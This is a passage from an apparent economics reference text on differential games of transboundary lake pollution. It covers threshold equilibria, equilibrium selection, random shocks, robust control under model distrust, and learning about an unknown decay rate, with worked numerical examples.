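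In the 2026 version of their work, Jaakkola and Wagener solve the problem with the *Filippov solution*, a concept from the theory of discontinuous differential equations. We can picture the stock hopping back and forth across 6 in ever smaller steps. For the movements to cancel, it has to spend 40% of the time on the high-emission side, so each country emits 0.24 on average, which equals half of the decay. Each country's payoff is the same weighted average of its payoffs on the two sides. This gives every pair of rules a payoff, and Jaakkola and Wagener prove that a country has exactly one best reply to almost every choice of rules by the others.

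In equilibrium, a country never alternates between emitting 0.6 and nothing, because that yields an average benefit of 0.168 a year, while emitting a steady 0.24 yields 0.211. Equilibrium emissions can jump at some level of the stock, but not if the stock is pushed back to that level from both sides.

The equation for rV above shows which other jumps are possible. At a given stock it is a parabola in E with its lowest point at (A + kP)/3, so two emission levels equally far from that point give the same value. Emissions can jump only between two such levels if a country's value is to stay continuous. Jaakkola and Wagener prove that a rule is a symmetric equilibrium of this kind if its smooth pieces solve the slope equation, its jumps leave the value unchanged, and its graph stays out of three forbidden regions. A rule that entered either of the first two regions would end in zero emissions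 in a clean lake or maximum emissions in a dirty one, and a rule that entered the third could not be extended to every stock.

Most of the incomplete rules in the older literature can be completed this way, but completing them can change the outcome. The rule that supports a stock of 7 meets the steady-state line at 5.09, and the simplest way to complete it is to make emissions rise abruptly to 0.735 whenever the stock is below that level. In a lake that starts clean, the stock then rises quickly and stops at 5.09. It reaches 7 only if it starts above 5.09.

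### A threshold that deters cheating

In the best of these equilibria for two countries with a clean lake, each emits between 0.72 and 0.76 a year until the stock reaches 4.40, after about three and a half years. Both then cut their emissions at once from 0.725 to 0.176, and the stock stays at 4.40. If it rises above 4.40, both increase their emissions gradually and the stock drifts to a new steady state at 7.63.

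Suppose country 1 emits an extra tonne when the lake is at 4.40. It gains 0.824 from doing so. If country 2's emissions did not change, the future harm to country 1 would be only 0.366, and country 1 would gain by deviating. But just above the threshold, country 2's rule has a slope of 0.067, so country 2 adds back 6.7% of the extra pollution each year while natural decay removes 8%. For country 1, the extra pollution therefore shrinks by only 1.3% a year, compared with 11.3% under the linear rule. This raises the harm to 0.824, which exactly cancels the benefit.

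Like a trigger strategy, this rule punishes extra pollution, but it does not require a record of who caused it. Neither country has to act against its own interest to carry out the punishment, because raising emissions is its best reply once the other country raises its own.

Below the threshold the incentive is reversed, because an extra tonne mainly brings the cut forward and so does the country emitting it little harm. Both countries therefore emit far more than they would under cooperation, which is why their payoffs are lower even though the final stock is also lower. From a clean lake each country gets 2.77, compared with 3.03 under cooperation and 0.79 under the linear rule, so the threshold closes 88% of the gap between the last two. Setting the threshold at the cooperative stock of 4.84 gives 2.75.

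In Jaakkola and Wagener's climate example, five major powers start with 0.5 trillion tonnes of excess carbon in the atmosphere. Under the best equilibrium from that point, the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes after 13 years, and each power then cuts its emissions to 0.12 billion tonnes a year. Depending on the starting stock, the best equilibria achieve 80% to 100% of the possible gain over ignoring the damage. Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that climate talks could aim for a stabilisation target followed by a sharp cut, because gradual reductions give each country weaker incentives. But their model has no cost of adjusting emissions quickly, and they acknowledge that such a cost could make such an abrupt cut difficult.

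### Why the linear rule comes last

One equilibrium *Pareto-dominates* another if it makes nobody worse off and somebody better off. Jaakkola and Wagener show that every other symmetric equilibrium with a continuous value Pareto-dominates the linear equilibrium, at least weakly.

The proof uses the stock of 6.06, where the two straight lines cross. There the linear rule's emissions are (A + kP)/3, the bottom of the parabola, so no equilibrium of this kind can give a lower value at that stock. If another equilibrium gave a lower value in a cleaner lake, say at a stock of 3, its emissions there would have to be closer to the bottom of the parabola than the linear rule's, and therefore lower. But the slope of the value function is E − A, so with lower emissions the value falls faster as the stock rises, and the shortfall would grow until the stock reached 6.06, where no shortfall is possible.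 The same argument works in the other direction for dirtier lakes.

The 2020 version concluded that the continuous equilibrium was the worst of all. The 2026 version makes an exception for equilibria in which the value itself drops suddenly at some high stock. These equilibria are traps because, once the lake is past that stock, the others emit so much that no country could stop the rise alone, even by emitting nothing, so each may as well emit heavily too. For the trap to hold with two countries at a stock of 10, the neighbour alone would have to emit at least 0.8 a year. It is easier to imagine with many small countries. Such equilibria can be worse than the linear one when the lake is dirty, but they are better when it is clean.

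### Choosing an equilibrium and reporting the choice

The main theoretical argument for the linear rule comes from games with a finite horizon. *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* shows that the feedback equilibrium is generically unique over any fixed finite horizon, although several can exist over an infinite one. If the two countries knew that the game would end and attached no value to the final stock, their response to pollution, m, would be zero at the end and larger the more time remained. With ten years left, it would be 0.0325, close to the 0.0333 of the infinite game. A modeller who regards the infinite horizon as an approximation to a long finite one therefore has a reason to choose the linear rule.

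De Frutos and Martín-Herrán mention a second criterion, which Başar proposed in 1977. It selects the equilibrium that survives when random disturbances affect the stock. In linear-quadratic games, this also leaves a single equilibrium. Jaakkola and Wagener conjecture that their discontinuous equilibria also survive a small amount of noise, with the jumps smoothed out, but they have not proved it.

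De Frutos and Martín-Herrán also ask what two countries would do if each chose its own starting emissions from Rowat's continuum without talking beforehand. In a clean lake each does better by starting higher, whatever the other does, so they end up with the worst equilibrium in the set, and even a prior agreement on the best one would not hold. In a dirty lake the incentive reverses and they choose the best one without an agreement. The argument depends on two separately chosen starting points being enough to put both countries on a matching pair of rules, which is a strong assumption when they cannot communicate. It also requires Rowat's condition, so it does not apply at the base values.

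Governments do talk to each other, however, and this is the strongest reason not to select the linear rule automatically. Jaakkola and Wagener argue in their 2020 version that players who understand the game and can communicate should never be observed playing the linear rule. The multiplicity also doesn't depend on payoffs being exactly quadratic. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, find that a linear-quadratic game with one stock generically has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many, and that these are stable under small nonlinear changes to the game. Multiple equilibria also arise in renewable-resource games. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that there are equilibria in which the stock stays close to the efficient level for as long as one likes, although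 all of them eventually overexploit it.

But talking can also undo the threat that supports a good equilibrium. Suppose the stock overshoots the threshold of 4.40 and reaches 5. Continuing with the rule gives each country 1.11 from then on, while agreeing to a new threshold at 5 would give each 1.38. Both would want to renegotiate, and a country that expects this has less reason to respect the first threshold. Jaakkola and Wagener concede that each of their equilibria has this weakness from some starting stocks. So a threshold equilibrium requires governments to coordinate once and then not renegotiate, which happens in few real negotiations.

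Since no criterion settles the matter, a modeller should state which rules the analysis allows. In the running example the answer changes a great deal:

| Rules allowed | Steady stocks they can support | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.50 | Other equilibria are better for both countries |
| Smooth, covering part of the range (Dockner and Long) | Between 6.06 and 25 | Payoffs after some deviations are undefined |
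| Continuous, covering every stock (Rowat) | 9.50 | Some best replies are discontinuous |
| With jumps but a continuous value (Jaakkola and Wagener) | From 0.65 to 9.50 | The countries must coordinate and not renegotiate |

In the last row, steady states below 6.06 are stable only from below, as at the threshold of 4.40. If pollution in the lake rises past one of them, it does not return to that level.

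A useful report gives the linear equilibrium and the best one from the actual starting stock, with discounted payoffs for both. It should also check any policy conclusion under both equilibria, because the direction of an effect can differ. If the decay rate falls from 0.08 to 0.05, the steady stock under the linear rule rises from 9.50 to 9.75, while the best threshold for a clean lake falls from 4.40 to 3.50. A study that solved only for the linear rule would find that slower decay makes the lake slightly dirtier, although countries able to coordinate on the best threshold would keep it cleaner.

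## Adding random shocks and doubts about the model

Floods, droughts and hot summers change the amount of phosphorus in a lake, and no ministry can forecast them years ahead. The usual way to include them is to add a random term to the stock equation:

dP = (ΣE − kP)dt + σdZ

Z is a *Wiener process*, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Over a short interval of length Δ, the term σdZ has mean zero and standard deviation σ√Δ. If σ = 1, chance typically moves the stock by about one unit a year in either direction. The countries know σ.

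### Shocks of a constant size

Without shocks, the HJB equation needs only the slope of V. With shocks, the curvature of V matters too. The square of a shock has a mean of σ²Δ, which shrinks no faster than the other terms as the interval gets shorter, so the right-hand side gains the term

½σ²V″(P).

In the linear-quadratic game, V″ is the constant −m, so the new term, −½σ²m, does not depend on P. Matching the coefficients on P² and P therefore gives the same m and b as before. Only the constant v changes, falling by σ²m/(2r). The two countries still follow E = 0.697 − 0.0333P, but the stock now fluctuates around 9.50 instead of settling there.

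Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and it holds because the shadow price is linear in P. A flood that adds one unit to the lake raises the harm from the next tonne by as much as a dry year that removes one unit lowers it, so on average the shocks give the countries no reason to emit more or less.

The shocks still make everyone worse off, because damage grows with the square of the stock. With σ = 1, they cost each country 0.42 in discounted payoff under the feedback rules and 0.39 under cooperation. Countries that commit to a calendar lose 0.63, because they leave every shock to natural decay. This weakens the case for commitment. From a clean lake, calendars gave each country 1.15 more than feedback rules when there were no shocks, and that advantage disappears once σ exceeds about 2.3. (Shocks that large would often push the modelled stock below zero, so the figure is only a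 rough guide.)

Certainty equivalence depends on the shape of the functions. A similar property holds in the fishing game of Levhari and Mirman (1980), where players have logarithmic utility and a random factor multiplies the fish stock. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2012), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, show that the shock affects only the constant in the value function, so it does not change the catch. When they replace the logarithm with a more general power function and adjust the growth function to match, more risk does change the catch, and it makes the commons problem worse in some cases and milder in others.

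### Shocks that grow with the stock

If a wet year flushes out a tenth of the pollution in the lake, the shocks are larger when the lake is dirtier, and their standard deviation is σP instead of σ. This is the same as letting the decay rate fluctuate randomly around a known average k, which is a different problem from not knowing k. *Precaution under mixed uncertainty* derives an explicit emission rule for a single planner who faces random decay of this kind and a possible jump in damage.

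In the pollution game the extra term becomes ½σ²P²V″, or −½σ²mP². It contains P², so it enters the equation for m, which for two countries is now

3m² + (2k + r − σ²)m − s = 0.

The formula for b in terms of m does not change. At σ = 0.2, chance typically moves the stock by about a fifth in a year, and the equation for m is 3m² + 0.16m − 0.01 = 0, which has the positive root m = 0.0369. If the countries cooperate, the equation is 2m² + (2k + r − σ²)m − 2s = 0, which gives m = 0.0677.

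| | No shocks | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear feedback rule | 0.697 − 0.0333P | 0.680 − 0.0369P |
| Cooperative rule | 0.493 − 0.0618P | 0.470 − 0.0677P |
| Mean long-run stock, feedback | 9.50 | 8.84 |
| Mean long-run stock, cooperation | 4.84 | 4.36 |
| Ratio of the two stocks | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| Discounted payoff per country from a clean lake, feedback | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Discounted payoff per country from a clean lake, cooperation | 3.03 | 2.76 |

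Countries emit less whether or not they cooperate, because a cleaner lake now has smaller shocks as well as less damage. The mean stock falls by 10% when they cooperate and by 7% when they don't. Part of the difference comes from the strategic externality, which grows because the shocks make each country respond more strongly to the stock.

The feedback rules and cooperation differ more in risk than in the mean stock. The long-run standard deviation of the stock is 3.4 under the feedback rules and 1.4 under cooperation. The distribution also has a long upper tail because a run of bad years makes the next shock larger. The stock is above 18.4 about 2% of the time, and at those levels the feedback rule gives negative emissions.

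### Emissions that nobody can take back

Emissions can be negative only if the countries can remove phosphorus from the lake. In *Tragedy of the Commons in a Stochastic Game of a Stock Externality*, Wirl (2008) therefore solves a game with random shocks both with reversible emissions, which can be cleaned up, and with irreversible ones. The reversible game has an explicit solution, but the irreversible one does not because its emissions cannot fall below zero.

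This constraint makes no difference to the linear rule in a lake that starts clean and has no shocks, because the stock never rises above 9.50 and the rule does not reach zero emissions until a stock of 20.9. With shocks, a series of floods can push the stock past that level, where both countries would like to remove pollution. If they can't, they may regret their earlier emissions, which gives them a reason to emit less before the floods come. Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth (2018), in *Strategic interactions and uncertainty in decisions to curb greenhouse gas emissions*, report that Wirl found greater uncertainty lowers emissions in his game, and lowers them more when emissions are irreversible.

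To solve the irreversible game, Wirl looks for a *stopping threshold*, a stock at which emissions cease. The HJB equation has one form below the threshold, where countries emit, and another above it, where they don't. The two solutions must have the same value and the same slope at the threshold. Wirl finds which thresholds are feasible but cannot rule out several equilibria, so random shocks do not necessarily remove the multiple equilibria found in the game without shocks. As players join, the non-cooperative stock still grows without limit and the cooperative one still falls, as happened when more full-sized countries shared the lake.

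### Random temperature and steep damage

Shocks of a constant size do change emissions when damage is steeper than quadratic. Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth (2020), in a later version of their paper, study two large regions that each emit up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. A region's benefit is 10E − E²/2, the familiar function with A = 10. The carbon stock determines a long-run temperature X̄, and the actual temperature X drifts towards it while random shocks push it up and down:

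dX = η(X̄ − X)dt + σdZ

The speed of the drift, η, is about 2.5% of the gap a year. Damage is proportional to e^X, so each extra degree multiplies it by 2.7. A one-degree upward shock therefore adds more damage than a one-degree downward shock prevents.

The size of this effect follows from a standard formula: if X is normally distributed, the average of e^X is e raised to the mean plus half the variance. Insley and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.1 from temperature records since 1880. This gives temperature a long-run standard deviation of 0.44 degrees and adds about 10% to average damage. At σ = 0.3, their high-volatility value, average damage is 2.4 times what it would be without shocks.

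Every two years one region, the leader, sets its emissions and the other then responds, which makes this a *Stackelberg game*. Insley and colleagues chose this order of play partly because a Stackelberg solution always exists. A Nash equilibrium may not exist, because the temperature is random but the carbon stock is not. In the 2018 version, they found one at about 65% of the combinations of stock, temperature and emissions that they checked.

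With low volatility, the two regions have a total expected payoff of 2,068 in the game and 3,206 under a planner. With high volatility, the figures are 558 and 2,081. Insley and colleagues report that the ratio of planner to game rises from 1.6 to 3.7, but the ratio exaggerates the change because the payoff in the game nears zero. The difference is a better measure, and it rises by about a third, from 1,138 to 1,523.

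Emissions fall in both cases. The paper is less clear about who cuts more. According to its introduction, the planner responds relatively strongly, but according to its discussion of the results, the relative reduction is much larger in the game. The exponential damage function is also a strong assumption. With quadratic damage, neither the planner nor the players cut emissions much.

### When pollution changes the odds

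In the games so far, the countries can affect how much a shock hurts but not how likely it is. La Torre, Marsiglio and Privileggi (2025), in *A Game of Transboundary Pollution under Endogenous Ecological Uncertainty*, let the pollution stock change the odds. Their game has two identical countries and moves in discrete periods. When each country emits E, the next period's stock is

2νE + δz(P + κ).

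The parameter ν is the pollution caused by each unit of E, δ is the share of the stock that would survive an ordinary period, and κ represents pollution from sources outside the countries' control, such as forest fires. The shock z takes either a high value z_H, which is bad for the lake, or a low value z_L. The probability of the bad shock is

a + (b − a)/(P + κ).

If a is larger than b, this probability rises with the stock and approaches a in a very dirty lake. La Torre and colleagues have in mind a stressed ecosystem that releases more pollution and absorbs less. If a is smaller than b, the probability falls as the stock rises, perhaps because people pollute less in daily life when they see the environment getting worse.

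Each country receives αE − E²/2 − γP per period and discounts by a factor β. (Their α plays the role of A, and damage is linear in the stock.) To find the best emissions, multiply the probability of the bad shock by P + κ. The fraction disappears and leaves a(P + κ) + b − a, which is a straight line in P. One more unit of pollution today therefore adds, on average, δ[(1 − a)z_L + az_H] units to the next period's stock, whatever the stock is now. Adding up the discounted harm to one country from a unit of emissions gives

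Ω = βγν / {1 − βδ[(1 − a)z_L + az_H]}.

Each country emits α − Ω without cooperation and α − 2Ω with it, because cooperating countries count the harm to both. Neither amount depends on the stock, so the strategic externality is absent and all the inefficiency comes from the stock externality.

Emissions are constant, but the stock keeps moving within a range, and in the long run it has a fixed probability distribution over that range. La Torre and colleagues compute three cases with δ = 0.6, κ = 0.5, ν = 1, α = 2, β = 0.95, γ = 0.5, z_L = 0.4, z_H = 1 and b = 0.5. The means in the table follow from the linear formula for the expected stock.

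| Probability of the bad shock as the stock rises | Emissions per country: without / with cooperation | Long-run range without cooperation | Long-run range with cooperation | Mean stock: without / with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (a = 0.5) | 1.21 / 0.42 | 3.34 to 6.80 | 1.26 to 2.85 | 4.53 / 1.81 |
| Rises (a = 0.8) | 1.05 / 0.09 | 2.91 to 5.98 | 0.41 to 1.22 | 4.77 / 0.73 |
| Falls (a = 0.2) | 1.32 / 0.65 | 3.64 to 7.37 | 1.87 to 4.00 | 4.24 / 2.27 |

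Even cooperation never produces a clean lake, but it lowers the whole range of pollution levels. The reduction is largest when a bad shock becomes more likely as pollution rises. In that case, the probability of a bad shock is between 71% and 75% without cooperation and between 47% and 63% with it.

In the first case without cooperation, the stock lands between 3.34 and 4.17 after a good shock and between 4.72 and 6.80 after a bad one, so it is never between 4.17 and 4.72. Similar gaps appear within each band, at smaller and smaller scales. The distribution is a fractal with no ordinary density function, and La Torre and colleagues approximate it by computer.

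La Torre and colleagues conclude that free riding does more harm when the odds depend more strongly on pollution, but their comparison doesn't isolate that dependence. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 also makes bad shocks more common at every stock in these ranges except the very lowest. If the probability were 0.8 regardless of pollution, Ω and the gap of 4.04 between the mean stocks would be the same. The parameter b, which helps determine how the odds vary with the stock, doesn't affect emissions. That result comes from the particular formula for the probability, which they chose because it makes the game solvable.

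### Guarding against a wrong model

In all these games, the players know the probabilities of the shocks. This is also true in Agram, Øksendal and colleagues (2025), *SPDE Games Driven by a Brownian Sheet with Applications to Pollution Minimization*, where the shocks vary across space as well as time. But real governments have to worry that the stock equation itself is wrong. If the equation leaves out phosphorus that sediment slowly releases, the extra inflow can look like a series of unlucky random shocks for years.

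Economists use the terms *ambiguity* and *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. *Robust control*, in the form developed by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, handles such situations by planning for a bad case that the data cannot easily rule out. In *Dynamic Games with Nature*, Xepapadeas (2015) describes this as a game against a fictitious opponent called Nature and applies it to international pollution control. Fu, Yi and Cheng use the same approach for two regions in *A Stochastic Differential Game of Transboundary Pollution under Knightian Uncertainty*.

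Each country in the lake game now fears that the true equation is

dP = (ΣE − kP + σh)dt + σdZ,

where h is an error in the drift that can change with the stock. Nature chooses h to make the country's payoff as low as possible, but it has to pay the country a penalty of θh²/2 a year. A high θ makes large errors expensive and represents a country that trusts its model. A low θ represents a country that doesn't.

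The HJB equation gains two terms that contain h, namely θh²/2 and σhV′. Their sum is smallest at h = −σV′/θ. Since V′ is negative, the feared error adds pollution, and it adds more when the shadow price is high. Putting this h back into the equation leaves −(σ²/2θ)(V′)². For two countries, matching the P² terms then gives

(3 − σ²/θ)m² + (2k + r)m − s = 0.

Unlike the shocks themselves, distrust enters through V′, which depends on the stock, and so it changes the rule.

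At σ²/θ = 1, the equation is 2m² + 0.2m − 0.01 = 0, which gives m = 0.0366. The intercept is b = A − g, with g = 2Am/[r + k + (3 − σ²/θ)m], so the rule is E = 0.621 − 0.0366P. If the original model is right and the feared inflow never comes, the stock settles at 8.11, exactly the open-loop steady state.

This happens because the feared inflow reacts to the stock in the opposite way to the neighbour. Country 1 expects country 2 to cut its emissions by 0.0366 for every extra unit in the lake. It also fears that the unmodelled inflow will grow by 0.0366 for every extra unit. The two cancel, so country 1 no longer expects anyone to clean up after it. With n countries, the steady-state shadow price is

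sP/[r + k + (n − 1 − σ²/θ)m],

and caution cancels the strategic response when σ²/θ = n − 1. The stock externality remains, because even a very cautious country counts only its own losses.

The countries must be very cautious to get this far. At a stock of 8.11, each guards against an extra inflow of 0.68 a year, more than the two emit together. Both plan as if the stock in the lake were heading for 13.9.

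### Relying on a cautious neighbour

Caution can make both countries better off even if their doubts about the model are groundless. If the original model is right, two cautious countries with σ²/θ = 1 each get 1.94 starting from a clean lake, compared with 0.79 if they both trust the model. These figures exclude losses from the shocks. Angelopoulos, Economides and Philippopoulos (2012), in *Public Good Provision with Robust Decision Making*, find the same effect in a game in which two countries produce goods and damage a shared environment, and call robust policy a substitute for cooperation.

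But each country would prefer the other to be the cautious one. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' game, the countries first decide once and for all whether to adopt a robust policy, and then choose production and pollution. The same choice in the lake game gives the following discounted payoffs if the original model is right, with country 1's payoff first:

| | Country 2 trusts the model | Country 2 is cautious |
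|---|---|---|
| Country 1 trusts the model | 0.79, 0.79 | 2.86, −0.06 |
| Country 1 is cautious | −0.06, 2.86 | 1.94, 1.94 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets more by trusting the model, whatever the other does, so both trust it and end up with 0.79. Caution becomes more attractive if the countries think the model may be wrong, because it then also protects them. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that countries choose robust policies only if they give enough weight to the bad outcomes.

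*Differential Climate Games with Heterogenous Players* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a climate game between a global north and a global south. A planner who prepares for the worst case loses some welfare if the benchmark model is right, but far less than the planner would lose by trusting the benchmark if the worst case is true.

Boucekkine and colleagues also find that model uncertainty brings the planner's solution and the non-cooperative one closer together. In the lake game, whether this happens depends on how cautious the planner is. If the planner adds up both countries' payoffs, including their penalties, the cooperative stock falls to 3.69 and the gap between the cooperative and non-cooperative stocks narrows from 4.67 to 4.41. If the planner applies a single country's θ to the joint payoff, the cooperative stock falls to 2.14 and the gap widens to 5.97. Anyone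 comparing robust cooperation with robust competition should therefore say how the penalty was scaled.

### When caution raises emissions

In the lake game a more cautious country always emits less, because emissions are the only thing it can change. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), in *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, let a single planner also invest in technology that reduces the damage from a given stock. The planner invests once, at the start, and then chooses emissions.

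They find that greater uncertainty always increases investment in damage control but can either raise or lower emissions. A more cautious planner may rely on damage control and emit more if it is cheap enough and investment in it responds strongly to uncertainty. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that when the technology is fixed, greater uncertainty always leads the planner to emit less.

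The reversal could occur in the lake through a change in s. Two countries that trust the model end up with a stock of 9.50. Caution at σ²/θ = 1 reduces it to 8.11 if s stays at 0.01. But if the countries also respond to their doubts by building water treatment plants that halve s, the stock rises to 12.2. Any investment that lowers s by more than about 22% makes the cautious countries' lake dirtier than the trusting countries'.

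Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas apply their results to a linear-quadratic climate model and conclude that a reversal is possible in theory but very unlikely. Their work therefore supports lower emissions under greater uncertainty in climate policy, but less strongly for a local pollutant that is cheap to treat.

Caution can also mean using less of an environmental remedy when the remedy's own effects are uncertain. Emmerling, Manoussi and Xepapadeas (2016), in *Climate Engineering under Deep Uncertainty and Heterogeneity*, study two countries that can cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but don't fully understand the impacts. Deep uncertainty reduces their use of the technology, both when they cooperate and when they act strategically.

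### Choosing the penalty

The penalty θ cannot be measured in a lake. One way to choose it is to decide how much the true model could plausibly differ from the working one. Angelopoulos and colleagues follow Hansen and Sargent and measure this difference by *relative entropy*, the expected log-likelihood ratio of the two models. An error h in the drift adds h²/2 a year to the relative entropy. Setting a limit on the discounted total determines θ, because a tighter limit corresponds to a higher penalty.

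A statistical test can set the limit. A fear is reasonable if the available data could not easily have shown it to be wrong. If the countries have 20 years of measurements, σ = 1, and the feared inflow is constant at 0.68 a year, a test that picks the more likely of the two models would choose the wrong one only about 7% of the time. Twenty years of data would probably have revealed such a large inflow, so the caution that exactly cancels the strategic response is hard to justify in this lake.

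If the countries consider only errors that the test would miss at least one time in five, σ²/θ can be no higher than about 0.58, and the stock settles at 8.76. In a noisier lake with σ = 2, the test would be wrong 22% of the time at σ²/θ = 1, so the same degree of caution is defensible. Once σ²/θ exceeds 4, the equation for m has no real solution, because the penalty is too weak to stop Nature from choosing ever larger errors.

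A longer record makes a given error easier to detect, so countries that choose θ by this test should raise θ as measurements accumulate. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead let each country choose its degree of caution only once, which in effect assumes that the country never learns whether its doubts about the model were justified.

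## Choosing emissions when the decay rate is unknown

Suppose that the two countries agree that the lake's decay rate, k, is constant but don't know its value. Studies of similar lakes suggest that k is either 0.02 or 0.14, with equal odds. Economists call it *structural uncertainty* when decision-makers don't know the value of a parameter or the distribution from which shocks are drawn. Unlike countries that distrust their model, these two can attach probabilities to the possibilities and calculate an average, but they still have to decide which quantity to average.

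The problem is easiest to solve in a *linear-state game*, in which both the damage and the stock equation are linear in the stock. Damage is cP, so each unit of pollution does c of damage a year to each country, however polluted the lake is. If k is known, a tonne emitted today does each country discounted harm of c/(r + k). Each country therefore emits A − c/(r + k) on its own and A − nc/(r + k) under cooperation. Neither amount depends on the stock, so only the stock externality remains, as in La Torre and colleagues' game.

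### Average harm and average decay

The decay rates 0.02 and 0.14 average 0.08, the base value. With c = 0.03, a country that puts this average into the formula gets a shadow price of 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. It is using a *plug-in rule*, which treats the best estimate of a parameter as if it were certain. But a tonne does harm worth 0.50 if decay is slow and 0.167 if it is fast, so the average harm is 0.333, a third more than the plug-in price.

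The two answers differ because c/(r + k) is convex in k, so its graph gets steeper as k falls. Slow decay (k = 0.02) adds 0.25 to the harm at k = 0.08, while fast decay (k = 0.14) removes only 0.083. The difference builds up over time. If k is 0.08, about 2% of a tonne is left after 50 years. If k is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14, the expected share left is 18%, nearly all of it from the slow case.

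| What the countries know or assume | Shadow price | Emissions per country without cooperation | Emissions per country with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know that k = 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| They know that k = 0.14 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| They use the average decay rate, 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| They use the average harm | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Using the average harm lowers emissions in both columns, but cooperative emissions fall twice as much because cooperating countries count the extra harm to both countries. The gap between the columns, which equals the harm that a tonne emitted by one country does to the other, widens from 0.25 to 0.333.

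Policymakers can still set sound policy under uncertainty by acting on expectations, as Kolstad and Ulph (2008) note. In the lake, this works if the countries use the expected harm over the possible decay rates, rather than the harm at the expected decay rate.

The size of the correction depends on how uncertain k is relative to r + k. If k is equally likely to be ε above or below its mean k̄, the plug-in price has to be multiplied by

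1 / {1 − [ε/(r + k̄)]²}.

Here ε is 0.06 and r + k̄ is 0.12, so the increase is a third. If the decay rate ranged only from 0.05 to 0.11, the increase would be 7%. With the original range and a discount rate of 1%, it would be 80%. A modeller can therefore often ignore the correction for a pollutant that clears quickly, but not for one that lasts for decades when governments have a low discount rate.

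A country has only a weak incentive to make the correction. Suppose both countries emit 0.75 and country 1 permanently reduces its emissions to 0.667. Its expected discounted payoff rises by 0.09, while country 2's rises by 0.69. If both countries make the correction and never learn k, each country's expected payoff, starting from a clean lake, rises from −0.78 to zero.

These results hold even if the countries are risk-neutral. *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?* (Bramoullé and Treich, 2007) studies a one-period pollution game in which uncertainty about damage does not affect the emissions of risk-neutral players. Risk-averse players emit less under uncertainty, because more pollution makes their losses more variable and cutting emissions works like insurance. Each player's cut also benefits the others, so a small risk can leave all the players better off than certainty would,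 for example when damage is proportional to a fixed power of total emissions.

The lake's countries get no such benefit. Pollution does more harm on average when the decay rate k is unknown with a mean of 0.08 than when it is certain to be 0.08, so the countries emit less. Each gets 2.34 from a clean lake if both know that k is 0.08, and zero if k is uncertain and they never learn it.

### A rule that moves with beliefs

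Two precise measurements of the stock would reveal k if nothing else disturbed the lake. For the uncertainty to last, the decay has to be noisy:

dP = ΣE dt − P(k dt + σdB),

where B is a Wiener process. The countries know σ and observe the stock and each other's emissions. The following derivation is this reference's own; the published result discussed below uses discrete time.

The shocks have mean zero, so for a given k the expected discounted harm from a tonne emitted today is still c/(r + k). Averaging over the country's current beliefs about k gives the shadow price

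q = c·E[1/(r + k)],

and the emission rule is

E = A − c·E[1/(r + k)],

where the E followed by square brackets stands for an expectation. Cooperating countries that share the same beliefs subtract n times the price.

This price is correct only if the extra tonne has no side effects. Because damage is linear, the tonne does not change the harm that other tonnes do. It could still matter if it changed what the countries learned, since their later emissions depend on their beliefs. To see that it doesn't, rearrange the stock equation:

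(ΣE dt − dP)/P = k dt + σdB.

The left side is the share of the stock lost over a short interval, which the countries can calculate from their measurements. The right side does not contain emissions or the stock. As long as the lake contains some pollution, the countries learn about k at a speed they cannot change, so they have no reason to emit more or less as an experiment.

The HJB equation gives the same answer and shows what a plug-in rule leaves out. Try a value function of the form V = v − qP, where v and q depend on beliefs but not on the stock. Matching the terms in P gives

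(r + k̄)q = c − Cov[c/(r + k), k],

where k̄ is the current mean of k. The covariance is negative because harm is high when decay is slow. At the example's values it is −0.01, so the equation becomes 0.12q = 0.03 + 0.01 and q is 0.333. Without the covariance, q would be 0.25, the plug-in price.

The covariance enters because evidence that k is low coincides with more pollution in the lake. If pollution falls more slowly than expected, the countries are left with more of it and also conclude that each unit will last longer. The plug-in rule accounts for a larger stock and for a higher price, but not for the two occurring together.

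As evidence accumulates, the correct price moves towards either 0.50 or 0.167. The countries consider these equally likely, so the price they expect to use in the future, on average, is today's correct price of 0.333. A country using the plug-in rule starts at 0.25 and should also expect to end up at 0.333 on average. Because it can predict this rise, its initial estimate of the harm is too low.

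### Known distribution, fixed beliefs and anticipated learning

Masoudi, Santugini and Zaccour (2015), in *A Dynamic Game of Emissions Pollution with Uncertainty and Learning*, analyse this problem for any number of countries, which can differ in their benefits, damage and beliefs. Their game moves in discrete periods. The next period's stock is

η(ΣE + dP),

where d is a fixed share between 0 and 1 and η is a random shock, also between 0 and 1. A high shock is bad news, because more of the pollution survives. The shocks come from a distribution with mean μ. With the lake's letters where they correspond, country i receives

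E_i(A_i − E_i − γ × the others' total emissions) − c_iP

per period and discounts by a factor δ. The parameter γ, which is at least 0 and less than 2, measures competition in a market. If countries sell similar goods abroad, one country's output lowers the price that the others receive. At γ = 0 they interact only through the pollution.

The paper compares three cases. In the first, the countries know the distribution of the shocks, but not the shocks themselves. In the second, they have beliefs about the distribution and plan as if those beliefs would never change. In the third, *anticipated learning*, they observe each shock, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and take future updates into account when choosing today's emissions.

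In every case country i's equilibrium emissions are

E_i = {A_i − q_i − γ·Σ(A_j − q_j)/[2 + (n − 1)γ]} / (2 − γ),

where the sum includes all n countries. Only the shadow price q_i differs:

| Case | Shadow price q_i |
|---|---|
| Known distribution | δc_iμ/(1 − δdμ) |
| Beliefs held fixed | δc_iμ̄_i/(1 − δdμ̄_i), where μ̄_i is country i's expected value of μ |
| Anticipated learning | δc_i × country i's expected value of μ/(1 − δdμ) |

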